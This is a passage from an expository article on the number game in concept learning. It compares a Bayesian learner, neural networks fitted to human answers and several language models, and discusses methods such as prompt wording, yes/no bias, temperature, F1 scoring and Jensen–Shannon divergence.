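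In the second stage, Lake and colleagues trained the same network on human answers to 178 of the 255 example sets, using another 26 to decide when to stop and keeping 51 for the final test. This training did not require the network to keep the original prior, the size principle or even Bayes' rule. If the network predicted people's answers to the 51 test sets better than the Bayesian learner did, it must have picked up regularities in human answers that the learner lacks.

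They also trained a network on the human answers alone and refitted the Bayesian learner to the same 178 sets. The table compares all six models on the 51 held-out sets, which provide 5,100 set-query pairs. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted probability of "yes" and the share of people who said "yes". The log-likelihood measures the probability each model gave to individual answers, and values closer to zero are better.

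| Model | Correlation with people | Error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learner | 0.66 | 0.302 | −31,333 |
| Network, imitation only | 0.65 | 0.307 | −31,436 |
| Network, human answers only | 0.54 | 0.221 | −31,465 |
| Network, both stages | 0.81 | 0.153 | −28,158 |
| Bayesian learner, refitted prior | 0.67 | 0.301 | −31,419 |
| Bayesian learner, refitted prior and likelihood | 0.78 | 0.166 | −28,737 |

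The Bayesian learner's correlation of 0.66 corresponds to an R² of about 0.44, less than half of Tenenbaum's 0.91. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so sampling noise must account for some of that drop, but it can't account for all of it, because the two-stage network reaches 0.81 on the same answers. The network may be close to the limit set by this noise. Even a model that predicted the true share of "yes" answers in the population exactly would have an error of about 0.15 where opinion is evenly split, and about 0.09 where nine people in ten agree.

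The network trained only on human answers has the worst correlation but a smaller error than the Bayesian learner. Correlation measures whether a model's predictions rise and fall with people's answers, while the error also depends on how high those predictions are. The Bayesian learner identifies the multiples of six but is often nearly certain about numbers on which people disagree. The network had presumably learned how often people say "yes", but 178 example sets were too few for it to learn arithmetic.

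### Refitting the Bayesian learner

The last two rows of the table show refits that help locate the problem. The first is the one mentioned earlier, with a separate prior for every hypothesis. If the learner's only fault were that it gave some concepts too much prior probability and others too little, this refit should have fixed it. But the correlation rose by only 0.01, and the log-likelihood on new sets got slightly worse.

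In the second refit, Lake and colleagues also made the likelihood adjustable, so each hypothesis could assign any probability to any number. This refit had 518,569 adjustable parameters and raised the correlation to 0.78. Most of the improvement therefore came from loosening the connection between a hypothesis and the numbers that count as evidence for it.

The refit doesn't show that people depart from the size principle, because it changed several things at once. With a free likelihood, a hypothesis that began as "multiples of 6" can gradually come to include other even numbers, until it is a different concept. It can also keep some probability after an example it doesn't contain, whereas the original learner would rule it out. Lake and colleagues informally tried adding a single parameter that sharpens or flattens the whole posterior, and it made little difference. A general tendency to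 draw weaker conclusions from the examples is therefore unlikely to be the main thing missing from the original learner.

Prystawski and colleagues improved on the Bayesian learner in another way. They had AI agents write models of human judgement as short programs, then criticise and revise them. Using the number game answers that Bigelow and Piantadosi collected, the agents produced models that predicted responses to new combinations of examples and queries better than any of the published models they had started from. Two quite different methods have therefore revealed regularities in these answers that the standard learner leaves out.

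### Multiples of six, multiples of eight

One of the 51 held-out sets was {66, 78}. Three rules on the learner's list contain both numbers: the 16 multiples of 6, the 33 multiples of 3 and the 50 even numbers. The size principle favours multiples of 6 over even numbers by (50/16)², or about 10 to 1. The Bayesian learner gives multiples of 6 a posterior of 0.53 and even numbers a posterior of 0.05.

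Lake and colleagues found that people mostly overlooked the multiples of 6 or found them less convincing. They fitted a mixture of a few listed hypotheses to the two-stage network's predictions, and "even numbers" had a weight of 0.46, about nine times its posterior in the Bayesian learner. The difference is clearest for numbers far from the examples. The Bayesian learner gives 24 a probability of about 0.7 and 20 a probability not much above 0.05, because 24 is a multiple of 6 and 20 isn't. Someone thinking of even numbers has no reason to prefer either.

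There are at least two possible explanations. People may have noticed that both numbers are multiples of 6 and still considered "even numbers" the more natural concept. Or they may not have noticed, since 78 is obviously even but fewer people know offhand that it is 13 times 6. The Bayesian learner can't miss a rule this way, because it has a complete list of the members of every concept. Researchers can't tell from the number game whether a person considered a rule implausible or failed to spot it, unless they also ask what the person noticed.

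The mixture for {66, 78} also includes "numbers ending in 6", which doesn't contain 78. The Bayesian learner therefore gives this hypothesis zero probability, whatever the prior. This may be one reason why refitting the prior helped so little.

After {8, 80, 48}, the Bayesian learner's posterior is even more concentrated, with 0.89 on "multiples of 8" and nearly all the rest on multiples of 4. The mixture that describes the two-stage network is spread much more widely, with 0.26 on multiples of 8, 0.24 on numbers ending in 8 and 0.17 on even numbers. People's answers showed these patterns too, but people also accepted all the numbers in the 80s, which the network did not predict.

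A single missing rule, "contains an 8", would account for much of this. The numbers 8, 80 and 48 all fit the rule, which covers exactly the numbers that end in 8 and those in the 80s. It is not on the standard list of hypotheses, and Lake and colleagues could describe the network only in terms of hypotheses on that list. A network that had half learned the rule would therefore appear to have learned "ends in 8". Lake and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss new hypotheses for this reason.

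These two cases fit a broader shift that Lake and colleagues found when they compared the network before and after training it on human answers. Even numbers, odd numbers and final digits became more influential, while powers and multiples became less so. People seem to rely more on properties they can see at a glance than the Bayesian learner does. Intervals also lost influence, but that result is harder to interpret because the example sets in the human data contained few ranges.

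### Distance from the Bayesian learner is not distance from people

Suppose one language model, given {66, 78}, accepts only multiples of 6, and another accepts all even numbers. The second generalises more like people do, but a researcher who used the Bayesian learner as a stand-in for people would conclude the opposite, because the first is closer to the Bayesian learner.

Something like this happens with {15, 39, 35}, an example from *CogGym* (2026), which compares human and machine answers across many psychology experiments. Only two of the 11 people who answered (18%) thought the program was likely to produce 41. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said "yes" every time, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. *CogGym* attributes the human answers to a mixture of two ideas, odd numbers and numbers in the teens and thirties.

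The Bayesian learner agrees with the language models about 41, giving it a probability of about 0.88 with a rule bias of 1/2 and equal priors within each group. "Odd numbers" gets only 0.14 of the posterior and intervals get the rest, but most of the probable intervals extend a little beyond 39 and so include 41. A higher rule bias would raise this probability. The learner reaches the language models' answer mainly through closeness, which is not the reason they gave, and its prediction is far from the judgements of the people it is supposed to describe. People's answers would make more sense if they thought in whole decades or preferred ranges with round endpoints, as Tenenbaum's participants did, because 41 lies just past such a boundary.

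*CogGym* selected this example because the gap between people and models was unusually large, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. It does show why a study needs to compare the language model with people directly, as Bazigaran and Sohn do. They too find a clear gap between people and the Bayesian learner. Even if people and a language model were equally far from the learner, they could still differ from it in opposite directions.

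### What an average can hide

All these comparisons use the share of people who said "yes". If half accept a number, each person may be half convinced, or half may be sure it belongs while the other half are sure it doesn't.

A group of people can match the Bayesian learner's predictions even if nobody in the group averages over hypotheses. Suppose a hundred people have seen only the number 16, and each settles on one concept and answers every query accordingly. Five choose even numbers, 38 powers of two, 27 squares and 30 the interval from 12 to 20, the same proportions in which the four-hypothesis learner described earlier divided its posterior. Seventy of them accept 64 and 30 accept 17, matching the learner's probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. The results match because the share of people whose concept contains a number equals the total posterior probability of the hypotheses that contain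 it.

The same thing can happen with closeness. After {16, 23, 19, 20}, one person might accept everything up to 23, another everything up to 25 and a third everything up to 30. Each person has a sharp cut-off, but the average of their judgements falls gradually, like the judgements of one person who becomes less confident with distance.

Taking a majority vote, as Padmanabhan and colleagues do with the human answers, can be even more misleading. In the imaginary group, a majority accepts only 1, 4, 16 and 64, because these are both powers of two and squares. The vote therefore produces "powers of four", which is narrower than any concept the group had in mind. Researchers studying whether people prefer the narrowest concept that fits could mistake this for evidence of that preference.

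Tenenbaum's ratings offer some evidence that individuals are unsure, because each participant could express partial confidence and, according to the thesis, most individuals' ratings looked like the average but noisier. However, this is an informal observation about eight people. The larger dataset has only yes/no answers, and its 606 participants averaged 450 answers each, so a typical participant can't have answered all hundred queries for more than four of the 255 example sets.

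To tell the two possibilities apart, a researcher needs many answers from the same person about the same examples. In the imaginary group, nobody accepts both 32 and 36 but rejects 24. Those who chose powers of two reject 36, those who chose squares reject 32, those who chose even numbers accept all three, and those who chose 12 to 20 reject all three. If all hundred people were instead unsure and answered each query independently, saying "yes" with the probability given by the group average, about 13 of them would accept 32 and 36 but reject 24. The average curves for the two groups would look the same, but only the second group would include people who gave this combination of answers.

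The test fails if people change their minds between queries, because someone who thinks of a new concept each time will give the same mixed answers as someone who is unsure. Repeating some queries, asking for confidence ratings and having participants write down the rule they have in mind would all help. A person committed to one concept should answer consistently and confidently, and describe a rule that matches their answers.

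Lake and colleagues trained their network on answers pooled across participants, so the weight of 0.46 for even numbers after {66, 78} could mean that everyone found the concept fairly plausible or that nearly half were convinced of it. They propose giving the network a separate set of adjustable values for each participant, which it would learn together with its other values. They have done something similar for younger and older adults in another categorisation task. In the number game, this could show whether people fall into distinct groups, such as those who look for arithmetic and those who look at digits, or vary more continuously.

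## Questioning a language model, and testing whether it prefers the narrowest concept that fits

Bigelow and Piantadosi's dataset has 255 example sets and 100 query numbers, which make 25,500 questions. A researcher can put all of them to a language model, but the answers will depend partly on how the researcher asks.

### Wording, and the pull of "yes" or "no"

Most studies ask the model a yes/no question, because that is what the human participants answered. Some models favour "yes" or "no" whatever the question is about. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 short questions about words like "probably" and "might". For example, if someone will probably be at a party, is it true that they might be there (yes), and if they might be there, is it true that they probably will be (no)? The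 table shows how five of the models did on questions worded without a negative, as they are in the number game.

| Model | Correct when the answer was "yes" | Correct when the answer was "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 45% | 99% |

A bias towards one answer may not explain all of these gaps, since the "no" questions test different inferences and may be harder. But Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, was clearly answering "yes" to nearly everything, and the direction of the gap varies between models.

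Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that language models tend to answer "no". Braun gave five models questions about legal texts, sometimes as a choice between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", and sometimes as a yes/no question. In English, all five answered "no" between 31% and 203% more often than they chose the equivalent label. Four also leaned towards "no" when Braun asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant the opposite. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because the two-label version listed the equivalent of "yes" first, and a preference for the first option would exaggerate the increase in "no" answers.

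A researcher therefore can't apply one standard correction to every model. The number game has no answer key, which makes the problem harder to spot, but a few queries have obvious answers. A model told that the program produced 16 should accept 16, and one told that it produced 16, 8, 2 and 64 should reject 33. Negating the question ("Will the program not produce 17?") is a riskier check. Hasan and colleagues found that accuracy across all their models stayed between 68% and 71% for five affirmative wordings, but fell to 29% for questions beginning "Does it not follow that".

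### One query per call, or all hundred

A call is a single request to the model. Bazigaran and Sohn asked all 25,500 questions ten times and averaged the answers. With a separate call for each question, that takes

255 sets × 100 queries × 10 repeats = 255,000 calls.

Braun paid $12.38 for about 38,000 one-word answers from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. At that rate, a full run of the number game would cost about $83. It would cost more with a model that writes out its reasoning.

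Listing all hundred query numbers in one prompt would cut the total to 2,550 calls. The model's earlier answers would then become part of the input for its later ones, and a model that had just accepted 2, 4 and 6 might accept 8 just to continue the pattern. People answering a long series of queries can be influenced by their earlier answers in the same way, so a single prompt is in one way closer to the human experiment.

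Separate calls also can't show whether the model uses the same concept across queries, because it starts afresh each time. To test this, a researcher has to put several queries in the same prompt.

### A word, a sample or a probability

Given a prompt, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word. Under greedy decoding, the researcher takes the most probable word as the answer, so a "yes" with a probability of 0.55 looks the same as one with a probability of 0.95. Under sampling, the computer picks a word at random according to the model's probabilities. The researcher repeats the question and counts the "yes" answers, which preserves more of the difference. With ten draws, the estimated probability is typically off by about 0.16 when the true probability is one half. Reading the probability of "yes" directly takes one call and avoids this sampling error.

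Companies don't always make these probabilities available. According to *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration*, OpenAI withholds them for most models in its GPT-5 and o-series, and provides them for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only with reasoning switched off. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) sampled 20 answers per question from Claude and Gemini instead, and its estimates of those models' errors were about half as precise as for models whose probabilities were available. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, notes that how well a model matches human answers depends on whether researchers read its probabilities, sample its answers or ask it to state a distribution.

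Even an exact probability of "yes" measures something different from the Bayesian learner's prediction. When the learner gives 64 a probability of 0.70, it is 70% confident that 64 belongs to the concept. A respondent with the same confidence could reasonably say "yes" every time when asked whether the program is likely to produce 64. Probabilities of "yes" near 0 or 1 can therefore come from moderate beliefs, in people as well as in language models.

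Temperature is a setting that makes sampling more or less random. At a temperature of 1, the computer uses the model's own probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most probable word (greedy decoding). If "yes" and "no" are the only options, any other temperature T raises the odds of "yes" to the power 1/T. For example, a "yes" with a probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, so a temperature of 2 changes the odds to 3 to 1 and lowers the probability to 0.75. A probability of 0.999 drops only to 0.97.

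Low temperatures can greatly exaggerate a slight preference. Bazigaran and Sohn found that at temperature 0, Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, often accepted nearly every number or none, and that raising the temperature made its answers less extreme. This would happen if the model's probability of "yes" was close to one half for most queries. If the probability were 0.55 for every number, the model would accept all hundred numbers at temperature 0 and about 55 at temperature 1.

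### Ten runs are not ten people

Asking the model each question ten times gives percentages much like those from the human dataset, where about 11 people answered each question, but the variation behind them is different. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) asked 108 people and the model Llama 3.3 70B to rate someone's ability from 1 to 5 after reading a sentence containing "even" or "only". The model rated each sentence 20 times in each of four layouts, at a temperature of 1. People's ratings of the "only" sentences averaged 4.31, while the model always rated them 5. Its ratings barely changed across temperatures from 0 to 2.

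Brousse and Radpour conclude that repeated answers from one model vary around a single fixed judgement, whereas answers from different people reflect real differences in interpretation. People who disagree about whether 17 fits after seeing 16 may differ in knowledge and schooling. If a language model accepts 17 in five runs out of ten, the same weights have produced both answers.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychological research, warns that counting a model's repeated answers as separate participants exaggerates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. A thousand runs would precisely estimate how one model responds to one prompt, but they wouldn't show how it responds to a reworded prompt or how the next version of the model responds to the same one.

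### Reasoning before the answer

A model that must answer "yes" or "no" immediately has to do all its computation before producing that word. If it can write first, it can list the properties of 16, rule some out and refer back to the result. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared the two conditions on a small artificial problem with an exact posterior. Google's Gemma 4 31B got the posterior exactly right when it could reason first. Without reasoning, it still identified the most probable hypothesis but gave the hypotheses the wrong probabilities.

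Reasoning also changes what the probability of "yes" means. Once a model has written "the rule is powers of two", it will accept 32 with near certainty, even if it could just as easily have written "the rule is squares". The uncertainty is now in which reasoning the model produces, so a researcher has to sample many complete passages of reasoning and average the answers. One argument for letting the model reason is that people can think for as long as they like in the number game. Forbidding reasoning is a better test of which generalisations the model makes spontaneously.

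### Scoring answers against the narrowest concept

Padmanabhan and colleagues made these choices to test whether language models follow the size principle. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Google's Gemma-2-9B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The first three are small models that anyone can download, with seven to nine billion weights each. All five used greedy decoding.

From the 255 human example sets, Padmanabhan and colleagues kept the 146 that fit at least two of their 33 number properties, since a model can't prefer the smaller of two concepts when only one fits. They then built a parallel game with 500 cities that appear often in web text, leaving out ambiguous names such as Nice and Victoria, and 18 properties such as being in Europe, being a capital or having an American football team. They wrote 50 sets of four cities and also used the first one, two and three cities of each,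 which left 181 sets after the same filtering. The sets of different sizes therefore come from the same series, unlike those in the number data. No people have played the city game for comparison.

Their score, F1, measures how well a system's answers match a given concept:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit is when the system accepts a member of the concept, a false alarm is when it accepts a non-member, and a miss is when it rejects a member. A perfect match has an F1 of 1. Simple accuracy would be misleading, because only seven numbers up to 100 are powers of two. A system that rejected every number would be 93% accurate for that concept, but its F1 would be 0. The table shows how several patterns of answers score after the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, which fit two of the 33 properties.

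| The system accepts | F1 with powers of two | F1 with even numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of two only | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| All even numbers | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Every number | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Only 16, 8, 2 and 64 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues report the F1 score of the smallest concept that fits the examples, and how often that score is the highest of any concept. They check whether both figures rise as the number of examples grows.

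A weakness of this method, shown in the last row of the table, is that a system that accepts only the examples counts as preferring the narrowest concept, even though it has not generalised at all. Its F1 with the narrowest concept also rises as it sees more examples. After 60 alone, the smallest fitting property is "multiples of 12", and the system scores 0.22. Once 80 is added, the smallest is "ends in 0", and the score rises to 0.33, then to 0.46 with 10 and 0.57 with 30. A rising curve is therefore convincing evidence of the preference only if the system also accepts many numbers it hasn't seen.

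The Bayesian learner's scores also need careful reading, because Padmanabhan and colleagues count it as saying "yes" whenever its probability is at least one half. Like a majority vote among people, this cut-off can make the answers look narrower than the beliefs behind them. If all 33 properties have equal priors, the learner gets a perfect F1 for powers of four after seeing 16, even though it gives that concept a probability of only 0.34. People also don't always choose the narrowest concept. Lake and colleagues found that people shown {66, 78} mostly pass over the multiples of 6. The useful comparison is therefore between the model's curve and people's.

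### Three prompts

The plain prompt describes the program, lists the examples and ends with a question about one query number. The second prompt puts two worked examples before the question. In one, the program has produced 36, 21, 75 and 84, and the answer given is that the program will also produce 24 because the numbers seem to be divisible by 3. The third prompt gives the properties of every example and of the query number. If the program has produced 64 and 96 and the query number is 49, the prompt states that 64 is even, a perfect square, divisible by 8 and so on, and includes similar lists for 96 and 49 before the question.

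With the plain prompt, both scores were low for all five models and mostly didn't improve with more examples. In most cases the models did no better than answering randomly or always answering "yes". GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples. People, by contrast, increasingly preferred the narrowest concept as they saw more examples, though less strongly than the Bayesian learner.

Padmanabhan and colleagues remark that the models said "yes" most of the time with this prompt. Their figures for the number game, below, show that this is true of Llama-3-8B and barely true of Mistral-7B, while GPT-3.5 said "no" most of the time.

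| Share of number queries accepted | Plain prompt | Worked examples | Properties supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 78% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 59% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 38% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 11% | 25% |

People accepted 24% of the same queries by majority vote, and the Bayesian learner accepted 12%. A model that accepts 85% of all numbers can hardly match a narrow concept, however it interprets the examples, so its low F1 is weak evidence about the size principle. A model's tendency to accept queries also isn't fixed. In the city game with the plain prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85% of queries and GPT-3.5 accepted 42%.

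Supplying the properties changed GPT-4o most clearly. On numbers, both of its scores then rose with set size much as people's did, and it accepted almost the same share of queries as people did. The set {93, 43, 83, 53} fits both "odd" and "ends in 3", but the size principle favours "ends in 3", the smaller concept, by 625 to 1. People, the Bayesian learner and GPT-4o with the properties supplied all strongly favoured "ends in 3", but GPT-4o with the plain prompt did not.

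Results for the other models were more mixed. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B became clearly more sensitive to set size with cities but less so with numbers, and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear pattern. GPT-3.5's answers usually matched the smallest concept better than rival concepts, but its F1 rose only a little on numbers and not at all on cities. It accepted just 7% of number queries, so it may have been close to just repeating the examples.

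The worked examples helped GPT-4o about as much as the properties did. They helped the other models only occasionally, and Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B sometimes did no better than chance on numbers.

### Do the models know the numbers?

A model needs knowledge of powers of two to recognise the pattern in 16, 8, 2 and 64. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested for this kind of knowledge with direct questions, such as whether 2 is even, and with questions about whole sets, such as whether 16 and 32 are both divisible by 4. The table gives average F1 scores against the correct answers.

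| Model | Single numbers | Number sets | Single cities | City sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

GPT-4o could identify the properties of individual numbers almost perfectly but still didn't favour narrow concepts with the plain prompt, so ignorance of those properties can't explain its failure. The city results support the same conclusion for the smaller models, which knew the cities well and also failed. Padmanabhan and colleagues found no overall relation between how much a model knew and how sensitive it was to set size.

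For the smaller models playing with numbers, failure to recognise the concepts may still be part of the explanation. Mistral-7B scored 0 on multiples of 11 and on the powers of every number from 3 to 9. It could not have preferred a concept it was unable to recognise, and worked examples showing it how to look for one would help little. However, the check has its own problem with "yes" and "no" answers. Mistral-7B scored 0.30 on even numbers, where answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.67. It seems more likely that the model handled the question badly than that it was unable to recognise even numbers.

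GPT-4o's lower score on sets, 0.78, suggests that generalising takes a step beyond knowing the properties of individual numbers. A model might correctly classify each number as divisible by 12 when tested on them separately, but still fail to confirm that all of them are. The number game requires this judgement about the whole set, and the plain prompt doesn't tell the model which property to check.

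### Missing access, or a giveaway?

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but lack access to the range of hypotheses, and that a prompt can provide this access. On this view, GPT-4o has roughly the preferences of a Bayesian learner once the prompt includes the relevant concepts. There is some reason to consider this help fair, since the instructions for Tenenbaum's original human participants included four sample concepts.

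The list of properties reminds the model which concepts exist, but it also reduces the task to comparing lists. A simple procedure could accept a query number whenever the number's list includes every property that all the examples share. This requires no knowledge of arithmetic, the size of any concept or how the program chose the examples.

After 60 alone, the procedure accepts only 60, because no other number up to 100 is both a multiple of 12 and ends in 0. When the program also produces 80, the shared properties are "even", "ends in 0", "divisible by 4" and "divisible by 5", so the procedure accepts the multiples of 20. After 10 is added, it accepts every multiple of 10. Its F1 with the narrowest concept rises from 0.22 to 0.67 to 1. The procedure always matches the narrowest concept better than any larger one, because every number it accepts also belongs to the narrowest concept. It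 would therefore pass the test for the size principle without using the principle.

GPT-4o can't have followed this procedure strictly. The Bayesian learner gives a probability of 1 to any number that has all the shared properties, so the procedure never accepts a number that the learner rejects. The procedure could have accepted at most 12% of the queries, but GPT-4o accepted 25%. A looser version that accepted numbers with most of the shared properties could explain the higher rate. The results with this prompt don't distinguish that looser strategy from Bayesian inference.

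The worked examples provide better evidence that GPT-4o needed access to the hypotheses. They don't include the properties of the numbers in the question, so GPT-4o had to recall these itself. They also don't teach the model to prefer narrow concepts, at least in the number game, because only one of the 33 properties fits 36, 21, 75 and 84, and only one fits the numbers in the other example. GPT-4o still moved towards the narrowest concept and accepted 11% of queries, close to the Bayesian learner's 12%.

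The city version is less carefully designed. One of its worked examples lists Beijing, Riyadh, Karachi and Phnom Penh and rejects Madrid because the program seems to be producing cities in Asia. All five cities are in the northern hemisphere, so the example shows the model that it should choose the smaller concept. If the model improves after reading it, it could simply be imitating the example.

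Even the better result does not show why GPT-4o chose narrow rules. It may have done so because 16, 8, 2 and 64 would be an unlikely sample of the even numbers, or because people usually describe such a list in writing as "powers of two". A researcher could separate these explanations by changing what the prompt says about how the examples were chosen. If someone had picked the numbers without knowing the rule, and the program had only confirmed that they fit, a learner that follows the size principle should accept other even numbers more readily, whereas a model that compares lists or repeats familiar descriptions should answer as before.

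### Newer models

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have released several generations since. Nobody appears to have repeated the three-prompt test on current models. The closest study, by Bazigaran and Sohn, was published eight months later. It asked plain yes/no questions and did not score the answers against the narrowest concept. Its results for Llama-3-8B fit the earlier ones. The model accepted 85% of queries under greedy decoding, and in the earlier test it had accepted nearly every number at temperature 0. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, mostly accepted only the examples, which would count as a strong preference for the narrowest concept on Padmanabhan and colleagues' first measure. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, generalised more systematically than either.

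The calculation is probably no longer an obstacle for recent models. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Gemma 4 31B, a model small enough to download, worked out the exact posterior. But the task supplied the hypotheses, so this result is closer to GPT-4o's success when it was given the properties than to its failure when it wasn't. It doesn't show whether a current model would consider the right concepts after a plain prompt, and the answer could depend on whether the model may reason first.

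## Measuring the differences and tracing them to parts of the model

Bazigaran and Sohn presented their comparison in December 2025 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They measured how far o1-mini's answers were from people's and from the Bayesian learner's, then altered the learner one part at a time to see which version came closest to people and which to o1-mini. They concluded that o1-mini relies on mathematical rules, makes little use of closeness between numbers and reasons by maximum likelihood. Their data are clear evidence that o1-mini rarely generalised from a single example, but much weaker evidence that maximum likelihood is the reason.

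### The models and their answers

o1-mini is a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. Its probability for each query number is the share of "yes" answers in ten repeats, after brief instructions to answer "yes" or "no". The human probabilities are also shares, from at least nine people per query.

For the other models, the paper reports only example profiles, without divergences or fitted parameters. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B showed the weak patterns described earlier. It is unclear which model the third was, because the main text calls it GPT-4o and the appendix calls it GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model. According to the appendix, it generalised to some extent, using several concepts, and its answers changed little with temperature. The detailed results cover only o1-mini, which is also the only model in the group that reasons before it answers.

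Nobody can repeat the o1-mini run through OpenAI's public service. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives 27 October 2025 as the shutdown date for o1-mini and recommends o4-mini as a replacement. Any further analysis has to use the answers Bazigaran and Sohn collected or collect new ones from a different model.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

For each example set, each respondent has a profile of a hundred probabilities. Bazigaran and Sohn measure the difference between two profiles with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

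The usual way to apply it here is to divide each probability in a profile by the profile's total, so that the hundred values add up to 1. If P and Q are the two rescaled profiles and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P(y) log₂(P(y) / M(y)) + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂(Q(y) / M(y))

Suppose one respondent sees 16 and accepts only 16, while another accepts the powers of four.

| Number | First respondent (P) | Second respondent (Q) | Average (M) |
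|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 16 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 64 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The first sum is log₂(1.5), or 0.585. The second is ⅓ × log₂(½) + ⅔ × log₂(2), or 0.333. Adding half of each gives a divergence of 0.46. If the second respondent accepted all fifty even numbers, the divergence would be 0.93.

Bazigaran and Sohn describe the measure in words and give no formula, so they may have calculated it differently. They could have compared the two probabilities of "yes" for each query separately and averaged the hundred results. The respondents in the table agree on 98 of the hundred queries, so that method would give only 0.02. The published averages are probably too high for that method. Their average of 0.56 for o1-mini and the baseline learner would require the equivalent of complete disagreement on more than half of all numbers. Or they may have taken the square root of the divergence,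 as some software does, which would turn 0.46 into 0.68. The calculations below assume rescaled profiles and no square root.

Rescaling removes information about how readily a respondent says "yes". The divergence between a respondent who gives every number a probability of 0.9 and one who gives every number 0.1 is 0. A low divergence therefore means that two respondents favour the same numbers to a similar relative degree, but one may still say "yes" far more often than the other.

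### From one example to four

After a single example, such as 10, 15 or 43, o1-mini accepted that number and almost nothing else. People and the baseline Bayesian learner, whose rule bias (λ) was 1/2, gave some support to nearby numbers and extra support to numbers that shared a rule with the example, such as multiples of 5.

A second example made a large difference. After {70, 15}, o1-mini followed a rule that fits both numbers, as people and the Bayesian learner did. After {10, 3}, people and the learner accepted numbers less readily the farther they were from the examples, but o1-mini showed no such decline. With three examples, people, the learner and o1-mini all mostly followed rules.

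Averaged over all the sets, people were closer to the Bayesian learner than o1-mini was to either. The gap was largest for sets with one number and shrank as the sets grew, until at four numbers o1-mini was about as close to the learner as people were. People's distance from the learner hardly changed with set size. Bazigaran and Sohn describe o1-mini as having poor sample efficiency, meaning it needs more examples before it generalises. The four-number sets are not just the one-number sets with more numbers added, so the trend may also reflect differences between the concepts involved.

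### Fitting the learner and removing its parts

To look for the source of the gap, Bazigaran and Sohn first adjusted the Bayesian learner's two parameters, λ and the lapse rate. They used a grid search, which tries combinations of set values and keeps the one with the lowest average divergence. They tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in eight uneven steps, then finer steps around the best values. The best fit had a λ of 0.9 and a lapse rate of 0.15 for people, and a λ of 1 and a lapse rate of 0 for o1-mini.

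They then built three altered versions of the learner. The first drops the size principle, the second answers from the hypothesis with the highest posterior instead of averaging, and the third answers from the one with the highest likelihood. Tenenbaum had tested the first and third on people under the names SIM and MIN. Tenenbaum regarded SIM as equivalent to an older theory in which people count the features that a new item shares with the examples, and MIN as equivalent to one in which they adopt the most specific rule that fits.

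The table gives the average divergence of each version from people and from o1-mini. The standard errors are 0.01 for people and 0.01 or 0.02 for o1-mini.

| Version of the Bayesian learner | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (λ = 1/2) | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Best-fitting λ and lapse rate | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Single best hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

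Among the altered versions, the one without the size principle fits people best and maximum likelihood fits them worst. For o1-mini the order is reversed. Bazigaran and Sohn infer that people rely on a rich prior and on averaging over many hypotheses, while o1-mini picks whichever hypothesis makes the examples most probable.

The two rows for learners that use a single hypothesis need some caution. Such a learner gives every number a probability of 0 or 1, but an average over several people can fall between 0 and 1 even if each person has settled on one concept. Ten runs of the same network tend to vary less than different people do, so a single-hypothesis learner would fit o1-mini better than it fits people even if o1-mini and the individual participants reasoned in the same way.

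### What the fitted values mean

With a λ of 0.9, people can still generalise by closeness. Using the 34 rules described earlier, equal priors within each group and no lapse rate, the intervals together have about 4% of the posterior after 16 and about 24% after 43. Their share is higher after 43 because it fits fewer and larger rules. After {10, 3}, the intervals have all of the posterior, because none of the 34 rules contains both numbers. With a λ of 1, the intervals have no probability in any of these cases.

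This creates a problem with {10, 3}, one of Bazigaran and Sohn's examples. The noisy likelihood, which they took from *Inferring priors in compositional cognitive models*, lets a learner without intervals make a prediction when no rule fits, but only if the lapse rate is above 0. The learner that best matches o1-mini has a lapse rate of 0, so it can't make a prediction for this set unless their list includes a rule that fits 10 and 3. They don't explain how they scored such sets.

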